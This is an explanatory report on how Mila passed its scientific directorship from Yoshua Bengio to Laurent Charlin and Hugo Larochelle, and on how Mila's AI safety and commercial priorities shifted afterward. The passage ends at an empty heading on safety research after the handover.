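# Mila after Yoshua Bengio: the change of scientific director and its effect on AI safety work

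## Mila, its scientific director and Bengio's roles before March 2025

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a nonprofit research institute in Montreal. It specializes in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded Mila and was its scientific director until March 2025. Laurent Charlin, a professor at the business school HEC Montréal, then held the post for some months. Hugo Larochelle, who previously ran Google's AI research laboratory in Montreal, has been scientific director since September 2025.

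Bengio is among the most cited scientists alive and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. From 2023 he became one of the most prominent researchers to warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he moved much of his research toward preventing one. He was Mila's scientific director at the time, so it is easy to confuse his work with the institute's. Telling them apart requires knowing what the scientific director decides and which other posts Bengio held.

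### From a laboratory to a shared institute

Mila began as a research laboratory that Bengio set up in 1993. In 2017 the laboratory grew into a joint project of the Université de Montréal and McGill University, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal as close partners. Mila became a nonprofit in 2018 and moved into new premises in the Mile-Ex district a year later. It also hosts professors from Université Laval, Concordia, Sherbrooke and the École de technologie supérieure. The federal government pays part of Mila's costs through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, also funds the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton.

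Mila grew quickly from the roughly 300 researchers it had when it became a nonprofit. By the autumn of 2024, the last before the change of director, its *Impact Report 2023-2024* counted 159 faculty members, 37 of them new that year, and 1,154 student researchers. A year later, Mila's *Leading in a New Era* counted 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers. Bengio was therefore one of about 160 professors when he left the directorship, although he was by far the most famous.

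Most of those professors' work had little to do with catastrophic risk. The projects Mila highlighted for 2023-2024 included a platform for identifying insects from images, digital models of the heart for detecting cardiovascular disease in women, a large dataset for training robots to handle objects, and software that reduces the energy use of heating systems. Mila also had 145 partner organisations, many of them companies, and supported startups that its researchers had founded.

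### Who runs what

In a guide for applicants, Mila describes itself as "a research institute - not a university". It grants no degrees, so students enrol at one of its partner universities and do their research at Mila under a professor with ties to both. Mila uses the term Core Academic Member for a professor whose research group works mainly at the institute.

Mila's chief executive and scientific director share its leadership. Valérie Pisano, president and chief executive since 2018, runs the organisation, while the scientific director leads on research. Pisano was previously a consultant at McKinsey and later chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil, according to Mila's *Valérie Pisano*. Mila (2018) announced Bengio's formal appointment as scientific director on 16 May of that year, 25 years after he had started the laboratory. The appointment was part of setting up regular governance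 for the new nonprofit. Two days earlier, the interim board had elected twelve volunteer directors, who were to work with Pisano and Bengio on training, research, technology transfer and "social dialogue".

Mila's board of directors appoints the scientific director. When Bengio stepped down, Mila (2025) announced that the board had appointed Charlin on the recommendation of a selection committee and had asked a second committee, with seven members, to find a permanent successor. While Bengio was in office, neither he nor Pisano was a full member of the board. An earlier version of Mila's *Board of Directors* lists both as observers, a status that ordinarily means attendance without a vote, so Bengio did not formally control the institute he had founded. The current *Board of Directors* lists mostly senior university officers and business executives. The chairman, Pierre Boivin, is chancellor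 of McGill and vice-chair of the investment firm Claridge.

Mila's *Leadership Team* also lists a vice-president for academic affairs and another, Benjamin Prud'homme, for "Policy, Safety and Global Affairs". Prud'homme already had that title in 2024, when he helped to organise Mila's first international conference on AI and human rights. So before the handover, an executive other than the scientific director already had safety policy as part of his job.

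### What the scientific director can decide

The scientific director's two duties, according to Mila's (2025) notice of Larochelle's appointment, are to chair the Scientific Council, a body of Mila professors that advises on research, and to "ensure the strategic orientation of its research activities". HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila’s interim scientific director* (2025) adds that the director organises the institute's research with the associate scientific co-directors, the members of the Council, the faculty, the executive team and the board. Much of this work is done in committees. When he left, Bengio spoke of the position's "administrative obligations" and the difficulty of combining them with his research on AI safety.

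Bengio was also scientific director of IVADO, a neighbouring research and training consortium that the Université de Montréal leads with four other universities, and that post gives a fuller idea of what such a job can involve. IVADO's *Call for Applications* (2025) for a successor listed the director's duties as developing a scientific vision, applying for grants, bringing researchers and companies together, leading the scientific committee and representing the consortium abroad. The term was four years and renewable, and IVADO meant the job to leave room for teaching and research. Mila's post may differ in its details, but it is the same type of job, in which a working professor coordinates other professors for a time.

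The scientific director coordinates Mila's research but has little power over it. Mila's professors are employees of their universities. Charlin belongs to the Department of Decision Sciences at HEC Montréal and Bengio to the computer science department of the Université de Montréal, and Mila has no authority over either department. Professors choose their own subjects, and Mila lists academic freedom first among its values. They also control much of the day-to-day money. According to Mila's *Future Students Welcome Page*, supervisors fund research master's students, doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, and applicants name the professors they would like to work with.

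Larochelle described the job in similar terms after his appointment. "I'm there to nudge [researchers] in interesting directions," he told BetaKit, comparing it with his time at Google, where he had managed a team of independent researchers. A scientific director with no interest in AI safety could not order a professor to drop it, and one who wanted much more of it would have to persuade colleagues or find the means to attract people who already worked on it. The director can shift the institute's declared priorities and the projects that need its common resources, but these changes would probably take years to appear in Mila's publications.

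### Bengio's turn to catastrophic risk in 2023

Bengio had taken an interest in the social effects of AI well before 2023. He helped write the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. Mila also uses "responsible AI" as a heading for its work on fairness, transparency, human rights and careful deployment. AI safety research is narrower and aims to prevent serious harm from highly capable systems, including deliberate misuse and the loss of human control.

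In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns of losing control over AI systems smarter than people. He understood the arguments but thought the danger was distant, since human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. He was glad that other people studied safety, but he did not act on the arguments himself and kept trying to build deliberate reasoning into neural networks.

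ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on reasoning, which he had thought was missing. He suspected that the gain came mostly from more computing power and data, without any new principle. By the summer of 2023, he estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He says his concern grew during the preceding winter and spring, when he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

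Bengio worried about what *How Rogue AIs may Arise* calls a "potentially rogue AI", an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Someone could build such a system deliberately to do harm. Developers could also create one unintentionally by giving a capable system goals and freedom of action without knowing how to make it pursue what they intend, so that it takes harmful steps toward an innocent goal. In Bengio's view, nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent reliably controllable, and companies were racing to build one anyway.

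Other AI researchers disagreed strongly, and Bengio wrote at length about why intelligent colleagues with the same evidence could differ so much. He acknowledged that his own judgement might be biased, but argued that decision-makers have to take precautions before the question is settled, on less evidence than a scientist would need to assert that the catastrophe will happen.

Bengio began speaking publicly about the risks of AI before he shifted his research toward safety. He first spoke about them in March 2023 and testified before the US Senate later that year. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, at the end of August 2023, he still described technical safety research as something he intended to take up. The clearest institutional step came in June 2024, when he launched Safe AI for Humanity, an independent research effort with its own team that looked for ways to design AI systems that are safe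 from the start. This was nine months before he gave up the directorship and a year before he launched LawZero, a separate AI safety nonprofit. The shift in his research was well under way while he was still scientific director, so the handover cannot have caused it.

Mila took some credit for the new direction in the foreword to its 2023-2024 impact report, which Bengio signed with Pisano and Boivin. The institute placed itself "at the forefront of research into the safety of AI systems" and followed this immediately with the example of Bengio's own appointment to chair an international report on the subject. That example is weak support for a statement about 159 professors, though a foreword is promotional and unlikely to survey who was working on what.

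### One person, several posts

By early 2025, Bengio had at least seven roles related to AI research or AI safety. Different organizations backed these roles, and most did not depend on his being Mila's scientific director.

| Role | Who confers it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific director of Mila | Mila's board | Chairing the Scientific Council, setting the orientation of research |
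| Full professor | Université de Montréal | His own research, and the supervision of dozens of master's and doctoral students |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair | CIFAR, the research organisation that leads the federal AI strategy | A research appointment from 2018, with renewal in 2023 |
| Scientific director of IVADO | IVADO's board | Scientific leadership of a five-university consortium |
| Leader of Safe AI for Humanity | Nobody; his own initiative | Research on AI that is safe by design |
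| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | An international mandate from 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Leading an expert assessment for governments |
| Public advocate on AI risk | Nobody | Essays, interviews, testimony to legislators |

CIFAR's *Yoshua Bengio* also lists him as a member of a United Nations scientific advisory board and of the board of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, and as co-director of a CIFAR research programme on learning in machines and brains.

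Bengio has probably influenced research at Mila most through his professorship. He did not need to be director to supervise researchers, and in July 2025, months after he had left the directorship, Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* page still listed many doctoral students, postdoctoral fellows, interns and visiting researchers under his supervision or working with him. He also remained a Core Academic Member and kept a seat on the Scientific Council, so he retained a voice in the institute's research policy.

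Bengio also gave up the scientific directorship of IVADO on 25 March 2025, three days before the announcement at Mila. IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) gives the same reason, that he wanted more time for safety research and international policy. Aaron Courville, a colleague at the Université de Montréal who wrote a standard deep learning textbook with Bengio, replaced him provisionally, and on 30 April IVADO (2025) announced him as the regular director. Bengio stayed on as co-leader of IVADO's research group on AI safety and alignment. He was giving up administration at both institutions and keeping the research, which fits his stated reason better than it fits a quarrel with Mila.

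For the same reason, "Bengio's successor" is ambiguous. Whoever became scientific director of Mila would chair the Scientific Council and have a say in the institute's priorities, but would not take over Bengio's students, his safety research, his international mandate, or the attention that governments and newspapers paid to his warnings. Mila's board could fill the directorship by a vote, but it could not reassign the rest, which would stay with Bengio unless he or the bodies behind his other roles decided otherwise.

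## The handover from Bengio to Charlin to Larochelle

Mila changed its scientific director twice in 2025. On 28 March it announced that Bengio would move to a new post, Founder and Scientific Advisor, and that Charlin would take over as interim director the same day. Larochelle started as permanent director on 2 September. Mila's two notices include the dates, Bengio's reasons and an outline of the search, but very little about how the selection committee made its choice.

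### What Bengio gave up and what he kept

Mila explained that the adviser's post would give Bengio more time for his AI safety research and his work on international AI governance. In his own statement, Bengio mentioned the burden of administration and said that for some months he had been pursuing "new avenues of research and activities on AI safety". He also said that he remained "deeply rooted and active at Mila".

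The posts he kept support that last remark. He kept his core membership, his students, his seat on the Scientific Council and his Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

The influence of the new post is harder to judge. Mila's notice placed it "within the organization's leadership" but listed no duties or powers. An adviser as famous as Bengio could have a great deal of influence or could seldom attend a meeting. His role on the Scientific Council is clearer. He had chaired it as director and now became a member.

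### Charlin's interim term

Charlin's appointment took effect at once, so the post was never vacant. The committee that recommended him must have done its work before 28 March, so the board knew of Bengio's decision some time in advance.

Charlin was a safe choice for a short term. He had sat on the Scientific Council since 2017, the year he joined HEC Montréal, and by his own account had been with Mila since its creation. He has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Toronto and works on recommender systems (software that suggests films or products) and Bayesian statistics, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk. In a statement to HEC Montréal, he said he wanted to continue his work "in a rallying manner". His mandate was to keep the institute's research organised until the board found a permanent director, which left little room for new priorities. In its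 annual report that autumn, Mila thanked him for ensuring continuity during a "period of strategic restructuring" but did not explain what had been restructured.

Published accounts differ on when Charlin's interim term began. BetaKit reported that he took over in May, and Mila's annual report gives his term as April to September. Mila's notice of 28 March made his appointment "effective today", and HEC Montréal announced it the same day. *Quebec AI institute Mila names Hugo Larochelle as scientific director*, a Canadian Press story in Pique Newsmagazine, also puts Bengio's move in March. Mila's notice is the best evidence, since Mila made the appointment and published the notice that day. The annual report's "April" is probably rounding, as 28 March was the last Friday of the month. BetaKit's date looks like a mistake, and it would shorten the interim term from about five months to four.

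### Did Bengio leave Mila to launch LawZero?

Writers often summarize Bengio's move as leaving Mila to launch LawZero, his AI safety nonprofit. Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*, a briefing for the Canadian business news site The Logic, wrote that Bengio "stepped down in March to launch" it. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, published around the launch in June, reported that he "plans to step down" as scientific director, more than two months after he had done so.

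The part about his motive is probably half right. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June, 67 days after the handover, and Mila had not mentioned it in the March notice. But by the launch LawZero already had more than 15 researchers, and during its incubation at Mila it had received donations from the Future of Life Institute, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, among others. Such a team and group of donors is unlikely to have come together in nine weeks, so Bengio was almost certainly preparing the organisation while he was still director, and it must have been among the activities that took up so much of his time. Mila's annual report later cited LawZero as an example of the commitment that the change of post was meant to serve.

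LawZero was not the only reason for the handover. In its explanation, Mila gave equal weight to international policy work, which does not depend on LawZero. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio traced the nonprofit to his change of direction in 2023 and did not mention the directorship.

Yoshua Bengio, Mila's best-known safety researcher, remained at the institute after March 2025, contrary to the claim that he left. He gave up only his administrative role as scientific director, and he kept his students and his membership. He built LawZero while it was housed at Mila. In 2026, his website still listed him as Founder and Scientific Advisor of Mila, alongside his professorship and his post at LawZero.

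### The search for a permanent director

Under the board's plan, the seven-member committee would first consider internal candidates, which Mila defined as members of its own faculty, and would look outside only if necessary. Preferring insiders makes sense because the job depends on persuasion, which is easier for a colleague the professors already trust.

According to Mila's notice of 2 September, the board and the Scientific Council appointed the committee's members between them. Mila's professors therefore had some say in who would choose their director. Bengio belonged to one of the two bodies that set up the search for his successor, as did Charlin, who could have been a candidate. Mila has not disclosed whether either man helped name the committee, or whether Charlin wanted the permanent post.

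Mila did not name the committee's seven members or the other candidates in either notice, or say how many other candidates there were. It called the process "rigorous" but did not publish the committee's criteria or say whether the search reached the external phase.

These gaps limit what anyone can infer about AI safety from Larochelle's selection. The committee may have preferred him to a candidate who specialised in safety, which would reveal something about the priorities of Mila's board and professors. Or perhaps no such candidate applied, in which case his selection would reveal almost nothing about those priorities.

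### Larochelle's career

Larochelle took his doctorate under Bengio at the Université de Montréal, when few researchers were interested in deep learning. He told Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t*, that graduate students then had to build their models from scratch and figure out for themselves how to make them work. He and Bengio published several papers on training such models. He then did postdoctoral work at the University of Toronto with Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award with Bengio.

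Mila's *Hugo Larochelle*, his official biography, singles out three lines of research:

- **Denoising autoencoders.** These are neural networks that receive a damaged version of some data, such as an image with parts missing, and learn to restore the original. To do so they have to pick up the structure of the data, and nobody needs to label it for them.
- **Autoregressive models.** A model of this type predicts each element of the data from the elements before it. Larochelle helped to popularise the approach for neural networks, and chatbots now use it to write text piece by piece.
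- **Zero-shot learning.** Here a model handles a category for which it saw no examples in training. Mila credits an early paper of Larochelle's with introducing the idea.

Larochelle's career in industry began with Whetlab, a machine learning startup he founded with other University of Toronto alumni. Twitter bought the startup in 2015, and he worked briefly in Twitter's machine learning division before moving to Google. In November 2016 he opened the Montreal office of Google Brain, one of the company's AI research units, and he continued to lead research there after Google merged the unit with DeepMind in April 2023. His team later worked mostly on environmental uses of AI, such as estimating the output of rooftop solar panels and detecting wild birds by their calls.

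Larochelle told Hemmadi that he left Google partly because of a "misalignment" over openness. The company had become more reluctant to publish its research and to work with academics. He considered this understandable because of commercial competition, but it no longer suited him. Bengio had moved for a different reason, having reorganised his working life around the danger that AI might pose.

Larochelle was an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal when Mila appointed him. Adjuncts usually teach or supervise alongside a main job elsewhere. He now holds a similar position at McGill and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. His biography also lists him as scientific lead at the AI company Adaption Labs and as an adviser to two startups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal.

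Larochelle's biography gives "deep learning" as his only research topic, and his recent papers include work on birdsong, on mapping tree crowns from drone images and on using language models to make forecasts. Two others are more relevant to safety. One proposes a way to remove toxic material from a language model's internal representations, so that hostile prompts or further training cannot easily bring it back. The other, BRIDGE, estimates how long a task would take a person from how well AI models perform on it. BRIDGE also independently reproduced a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of task models can complete half the time doubles about every six months. Neither paper deals with loss of control, although measurements like those in BRIDGE are useful to people who worry about it.

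### An insider who came from outside

Larochelle could be considered either an outsider or an insider at Mila, depending on whether one looks at his employment or at his training and personal ties. He had worked for Google for almost nine years and held no full-time professorship at Mila during that time. In welcoming him, Pisano stressed his "nearly ten years" at some of the world's largest technology companies. But he had trained in the laboratory that became Mila, lived and worked in the same city, and supervised students at the Université de Montréal. Mila calls him "a longtime member of the Mila community" in its annual report. It has not said whether an adjunct counted as faculty for the first phase of the search.

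Bengio and Charlin both held the directorship alongside a full-time professorship, but Larochelle has only adjunct posts, so running Mila's research is presumably his main job. According to Hemmadi, the director decides who may affiliate with Mila, encourages researchers to collaborate, helps to raise money and has a say in the institute's programmes for startups.

As a former student of Mila's founder, Larochelle was about as reassuring a choice for continuity as Mila could have made. In the September notice, Bengio praised Larochelle's rigour, creativity and vision, and said their collaboration of more than 20 years would continue "in a new form". Professors who had liked Mila under Bengio had no reason to fear dismissals or a change in scientific taste.

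Their closeness could also limit Larochelle's independence. Unless Bengio has since given up his seat, Larochelle chairs a council on which his former supervisor sits, and he may find it awkward to overrule the institute's founder. There is no public sign that he has deferred to Bengio, and several facts make it less likely. Larochelle finished his doctorate long ago, also trained with Hinton, and then spent about a decade building a reputation and running a laboratory without Bengio's help. Bengio also asked for less administration, and he would hardly have given up the chair of the council if he wanted to keep control of Mila's affairs.

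His independence from companies deserves at least as much attention. He also works for one AI company and advises two startups, so he could face a conflict of interest when Mila chooses its partners or supports new ventures. To its credit, Mila discloses these roles in his biography, but it does not say there how it handles such conflicts.

A doctorate under Bengio is also poor evidence that Larochelle agrees with him about the dangers of AI. Bengio taught him to train neural networks, and changed his mind about the dangers only in 2023, well over a decade after Larochelle wrote his thesis. After his appointment, Larochelle told BetaKit that he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but considered it ready for wide adoption by businesses, a much more relaxed view than any Bengio has expressed in recent years.

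### The parallel succession at IVADO

The succession at IVADO, which began in the same week, makes a useful comparison.

| | Mila | IVADO |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Bengio's move | 28 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 |
| His new title | Founder and Scientific Advisor | Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director |
| Scientific body on which he stayed | Scientific Council | Scientific Committee |
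| Interim director | Laurent Charlin | Aaron Courville |
| Candidates | Mila's faculty first, outsiders if necessary | Open call until 11 April |
| Selection committee | Seven members, unnamed | Nine members: five from the partner universities, three from member organisations, and the chief executive |
| Permanent director | Hugo Larochelle, from 2 September | Aaron Courville, announced 30 April |
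| Time from Bengio's move | 158 days | 36 days |

Each institution created an advisory title for Bengio that recalled his part in its founding, and each had an interim director ready when it announced the change. Since the two announcements came so close together, Bengio had very likely decided to give up both jobs at once.

The searches that followed differed more. IVADO's was more transparent. It invited applications from anyone interested and disclosed the make-up of its committee, though not the members' names. But candidates had only 17 days to apply, and Courville, IVADO's scientific adviser since 2022, was already interim director. The consortium confirmed him 19 days after the deadline. Mila started with a stated preference for its own professors, took more than four times as long as IVADO, and chose Larochelle, who came from Google.

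Courville is a founding member of Mila and a colleague and co-author of Bengio's, and he is at least as close to Bengio as Larochelle is. Bengio has taught or worked with so many of Montreal's senior deep learning researchers that either institution would have struggled to find a strong local candidate with no tie to him. Mila's choice of a former student is therefore less remarkable than it first appears.

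When he took office, Courville told IVADO that his priority was a strong connection between the consortium and the academic community. He also spoke of leadership on ethics and interdisciplinary work. He did not mention AI safety in his published remarks, though IVADO had kept Bengio as co-leader of its research group on that subject.

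## What Larochelle set out to do at Mila

Like Courville at IVADO, Larochelle took office without naming AI safety among his priorities. He told BetaKit in September 2025 that he wanted to maintain Mila's "high calibre of research", help professors and students commercialise their work, and support the creation of startups. Over the following year, Mila announced a computing hub, a venture capital fund and an AI package for businesses. BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research* dates a "renewed focus" on commercialisation from his appointment. Most of the evidence suggests that the shift began before he arrived and that others at Mila were leading it.

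### The research agenda

In November, Larochelle told Hemmadi that he was encouraging professors and students to do more of what he called "AI and x", where "x" is another field such as ecology, chemistry or medicine. He believes that innovation comes from people with different expertise finding where their ideas overlap, and Mila, with more than 1,500 affiliated researchers, is large enough to bring many of them together. AI has also become much easier to use since he was a student. A researcher can now often make good progress by collecting specialised data, such as data on trees or proteins, and feeding it into an existing system.

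His own example is a project with Mélisande Teng, a doctoral student, and Etienne Laliberté, an ecologist at the Université de Montréal. They train models to count the trees in a forest and identify their species from drone footage. The results could help check whether forests planted to absorb carbon exist and grow as promised, in a market where buyers worry about fraud. Laliberté then went through Mila's entrepreneurship programme and founded a company, Rubisco AI, to sell the technology, so for Larochelle interdisciplinary research and commercialisation can be stages of the same project.

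He also wants academics to take up problems that industry neglects. Many company laboratories concentrate on making transformer models, the type behind ChatGPT, larger and turning them into products. Larochelle would like universities to look for ways to train AI with much less energy and to build systems that can learn continually. He argued that AI still lacks some "core, scientific foundational ingredients", and that nonprofit laboratories can work on health or the environment even without the prospect of a big business. Some AI safety research would fit this argument well, since a company may have little commercial reason to pay for it, though Larochelle did not use it as an example.

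Mila's stated research priorities suit Larochelle's agenda. In late 2026 its website listed six: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics. AI safety is not listed separately and presumably falls under responsible AI. Larochelle can take only limited credit for the list, because Mila was already promoting similar applied work when Bengio was director.

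### Larochelle and Bengio on risk

Larochelle has spoken only briefly about the risks of AI. In the September interview, he called himself "vigilant" and favoured wide adoption by businesses. He also welcomed the federal government's new interest in promoting AI and expected Mila to help in "nurturing that technology the right way". In November he spoke about AI literacy and responsible adoption, and said Canada could lead in a different way from Silicon Valley.

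Larochelle was more specific in June 2026, when the federal government published a national AI strategy, "AI for All". In Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), he mentioned the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Mila's AI Safety Studio, a group of safety projects, as ways for the country to guide AI development "responsibly and on our own terms". By then he was presenting safety work as part of what Mila does, though his first subject was still funding for research posts.

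Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe since 2023, is much more alarmed. In early 2026 he presented the second International AI Safety Report. Vietnam Investment Review quoted him as saying that the capabilities and potential risks of models had both risen sharply over the previous year. He said the gap between the pace of the technology and people's ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge".

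Larochelle was mostly discussing whether businesses should use existing AI, and Bengio whether anyone can control the more autonomous systems that companies are building. A person could consistently recommend today's tools to a hospital and fear what the same developers will release in a few years. Bengio has published an estimate of when AI might match human abilities and a detailed account of how it could escape control. Larochelle gave neither in his two interviews, so they do not show which side he takes in the dispute about catastrophic risk.

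Larochelle's most urgent concern is that Canada makes too little use of AI, while Bengio's is that safeguards are falling behind. These concerns conflict only if faster adoption makes the safeguards problem worse. Software that counts trees hardly affects that problem, but giving AI agents wide access to company systems could make it much worse, because more organisations would then depend on software whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

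### Computing with Hypertec and 5C

Mila (2025) announced the first of its large new projects on 25 September 2025, 23 days after Larochelle started. Mila planned to work with two Montreal companies, the hardware maker Hypertec and the data-centre operator 5C, on a "Sovereign AI Research Hub" at Hypertec's new campus in LaSalle, in the south of the city. The partners put the total investment at up to C$250 million.

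Very little of the C$250 million is Mila's. According to BetaKit's *Mila partners with Hypertec and 5C to launch Sovereign AI Research Hub*, the two companies are the investors, and the site will also be Hypertec's global headquarters. The Logic (2025) reported that the figure is Hypertec's estimate of the cost to build, power and equip the facility. Mila still listed "the $250 million Sovereign AI Research Hub" among its strategic initiatives in its annual report that autumn, which makes the institute's part look larger than it is.

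Mila contributes the expertise of its technical staff, who will use the hub to make AI processing more efficient and develop new designs for computing equipment. They had already built Milabench, a tool that measures how well different processors handle typical AI research tasks. At the hub they can test new chips from several manufacturers, as well as cooling methods that the partners estimate could cut energy use and costs by up to half. The site will have up to three megawatts of capacity, which is useful for experiments but small compared with the more than two gigawatts that 5C has built or plans.

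The partners promised secure infrastructure that would keep Canadian data in the country. Data security is separate from preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Safety researchers also need computing power and might benefit from the hub, but the planned work is on efficiency.

### The Venture Scientist Fund

On 21 January 2026, Mila and Inovia Capital, a Canadian investment firm, launched the Venture Scientist Fund to invest in new companies based on academic AI research (Mila, 2026). Mila presented the fund as a response to Canada having about 10% of the world's top AI researchers but attracting less than 2% of global venture capital for AI. The fund will work with the startup programmes of Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii, and will often get involved before a company formally exists.

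Mila aims to raise US$100 million for the fund and back about 55 companies, an average of a little under US$2 million each. In February, BetaKit reported that Mila was still raising the money. If it succeeds, the effect could be large by local standards, since the fund would exceed the total of just over $85 million that Mila's startups had raised by July 2025.

Mila and Inovia said the fund was meant to keep talent and intellectual property in Canada and build globally important companies. They announced no safety requirement for the companies it backs and did not name AI safety as a field for investment. One of the fund's chosen fields is "foundational AI", so it could finance work on more capable general systems. A startup that makes tools for testing AI could also qualify.

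### Open-source AI with Mozilla

Mila began a research partnership with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, in March 2026. The two organisations extended it on 17 September at ALL IN, a large AI conference in Montreal. Mozilla said that many organisations would like to run an open-source AI model on their own machines but lack the engineers to make it secure and connect it to their other software. Mozilla found in its research that 79% of developers who add AI functions use open models, but only 53% of teams reach production.

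Mila and Mozilla are building an open standard that defines how the parts of an AI system connect, so that an organisation can replace any part with a better one. They are also building a working version that anyone can install. For example, a small manufacturer could use it as a private assistant that searches manuals and past project files, drafts reports and helps to write code, without sending company data to an outside provider. Mila leads the technical work. According to BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses*, the partners expect to publish technical standards within six months, or by March 2027.

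Mozilla put in an initial C$5 million and Hypertec C$1 million for the first year. Federal money may soon exceed both. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the government's support was "in the tens of millions", but BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* reported the same day that Mila was still negotiating the funding.

This project has more to do with safety than the hub or the fund, but only to a limited extent. The package will include governance tools and access control, which help an organisation decide who may use the system and what data it can reach. These can prevent leaks and some misuse by staff. The organisation that installs the package also chooses the model and the controls, so its other safeguards will depend on how careful it is. In Mozilla's announcement of the original partnership in March, Pisano had said that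 the next frontier in AI was trustworthiness as well as capability. She and Mozilla connected trustworthiness mainly with openness, transparency and less dependence on closed systems. Bengio is concerned with whether an AI system will do what people intend, which a company may not know even if it owns the system outright.

Mila has committed itself to open-source AI, but not exclusively. In July 2026 it announced that Anthropic would give Mila researchers access to its Claude models for work on subjects including responsible AI, health and sustainability (Mila, 2026). The Mozilla package is meant to undercut commercial products, including Claude, on price.

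### Research cooperation and public money

The agreement with Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, has a more academic purpose. On 8 October, Mila and Inria announced plans to strengthen cooperation between Canada and France in AI research (Mila, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Mila had entered a similar partnership with DFKI, the German research centre for AI. Pisano had done preparatory work for such agreements. Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global* describes how she led the institute's international outreach in 2025 and visited France several times.

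On 27 February 2026, Mila announced C$36 million from the Quebec government for AI research and talent (Mila, 2026). This funding attracted less attention than the hub or the fund but, judging by the sums, may matter more to the institute's finances.

| Project | Announced | Sum | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Research Hub | 25 September 2025 | Up to C$250 million | Hypertec and 5C, for a site that is also Hypertec's headquarters |
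| Venture Scientist Fund | 21 January 2026 | US$100 million | A target, to raise from investors and invest in startups |
| Quebec research funding | 27 February 2026 | C$36 million | The Quebec government |
| Open-source AI with Mozilla | 17 September 2026 | C$6 million | Mozilla and Hypertec; federal money under negotiation |

The two largest of the four sums will go to a company's campus and to startups. The Quebec money, which is for research, is the largest that a funder has firmly promised for Mila's own work.

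### Did the change of director cause the commercial emphasis?

BetaKit's view that the new focus came with Larochelle has some support. Two of his three priorities in September 2025 concerned commerce, and he had co-founded and sold a startup. In their foreword to Mila's 2025 annual report, he and Mila's two other leaders, Pisano and Boivin, listed the launch of LawZero and the first International AI Safety Report among the past year's achievements. For the year ahead, they promised new Canadian ventures and better AI literacy but did not mention safety. The foreword Bengio had signed a year earlier placed Mila at the forefront of safety research.

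But the venture programme is older than Larochelle's appointment. On 9 July 2025, eight weeks before he started, Mila appointed Stephane Marceau, an entrepreneur and investor, as managing director of AI ventures and said it was stepping up its work with startups (Mila, 2025). By then it had incubated more than 50 startups and trained or coached nearly 200 students in entrepreneurship. Most of this must have happened while Bengio was director. Stéphane Létourneau, Mila's executive vice-president, spoke at the time of a "significant acceleration in funding of AI ventures". He may already have been referring to plans for the fund.

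The computing hub cannot have been Larochelle's idea either, since three organisations would not usually agree on such a project in 23 days, and Hypertec broke ground on its campus in March 2025, the month Bengio stepped down. Mila was also already expanding its computing resources. In April 2025 it launched TamIA, a computing cluster for academic AI research, with Université Laval and the computing organisation Calcul Québec.

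The Venture Scientist Fund and the Mozilla partnership look more like Pisano's projects than Larochelle's, though both came after his arrival. Pisano spoke for Mila when it announced the hub, the fund and the Mozilla initiative. That alone would be weak evidence, since chief executives usually speak at such moments, but it is consistent with the scientific director's duties, which include only a supporting role in fundraising and startup programmes.

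Federal policy supported the same goals, and the government was already promoting AI adoption when Larochelle took office. Solomon praised the computing hub and joined Pisano for the launch of the Venture Scientist Fund. The national strategy of June 2026 then offered money for entrepreneurs in residence, open-source projects and AI literacy, and Mila pointed out how well its fund and its work with Mozilla matched these priorities. Both were older than the strategy, but it gave Mila a reason to expand them. By September the government had made the institute responsible for the open-source part.

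Amii is a useful comparison because Bengio was never its scientific director. In Edmonton, Amii and the University of Alberta created 20 faculty positions for researchers applying AI to fields such as health and energy, which is very close to Larochelle's "AI and x". Amii also takes part in the Venture Scientist Fund, and the federal government gave it a C$13 million AI literacy programme. The two institutes had different leaders but the same federal funder, and both were moving in the same direction, so much of the change at Mila would probably have happened under any director.

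Mila's existing plans may have influenced its choice of Larochelle. It expanded its venture programme in July 2025, while the committee was still looking for a permanent scientific director. Its board, which includes many business executives, could well have liked a candidate who had founded a company and run a laboratory at Google. This is a guess, but it would explain why Larochelle's priorities matched the institute's plans so closely from his first week.

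## AI safety research at Mila after the handover

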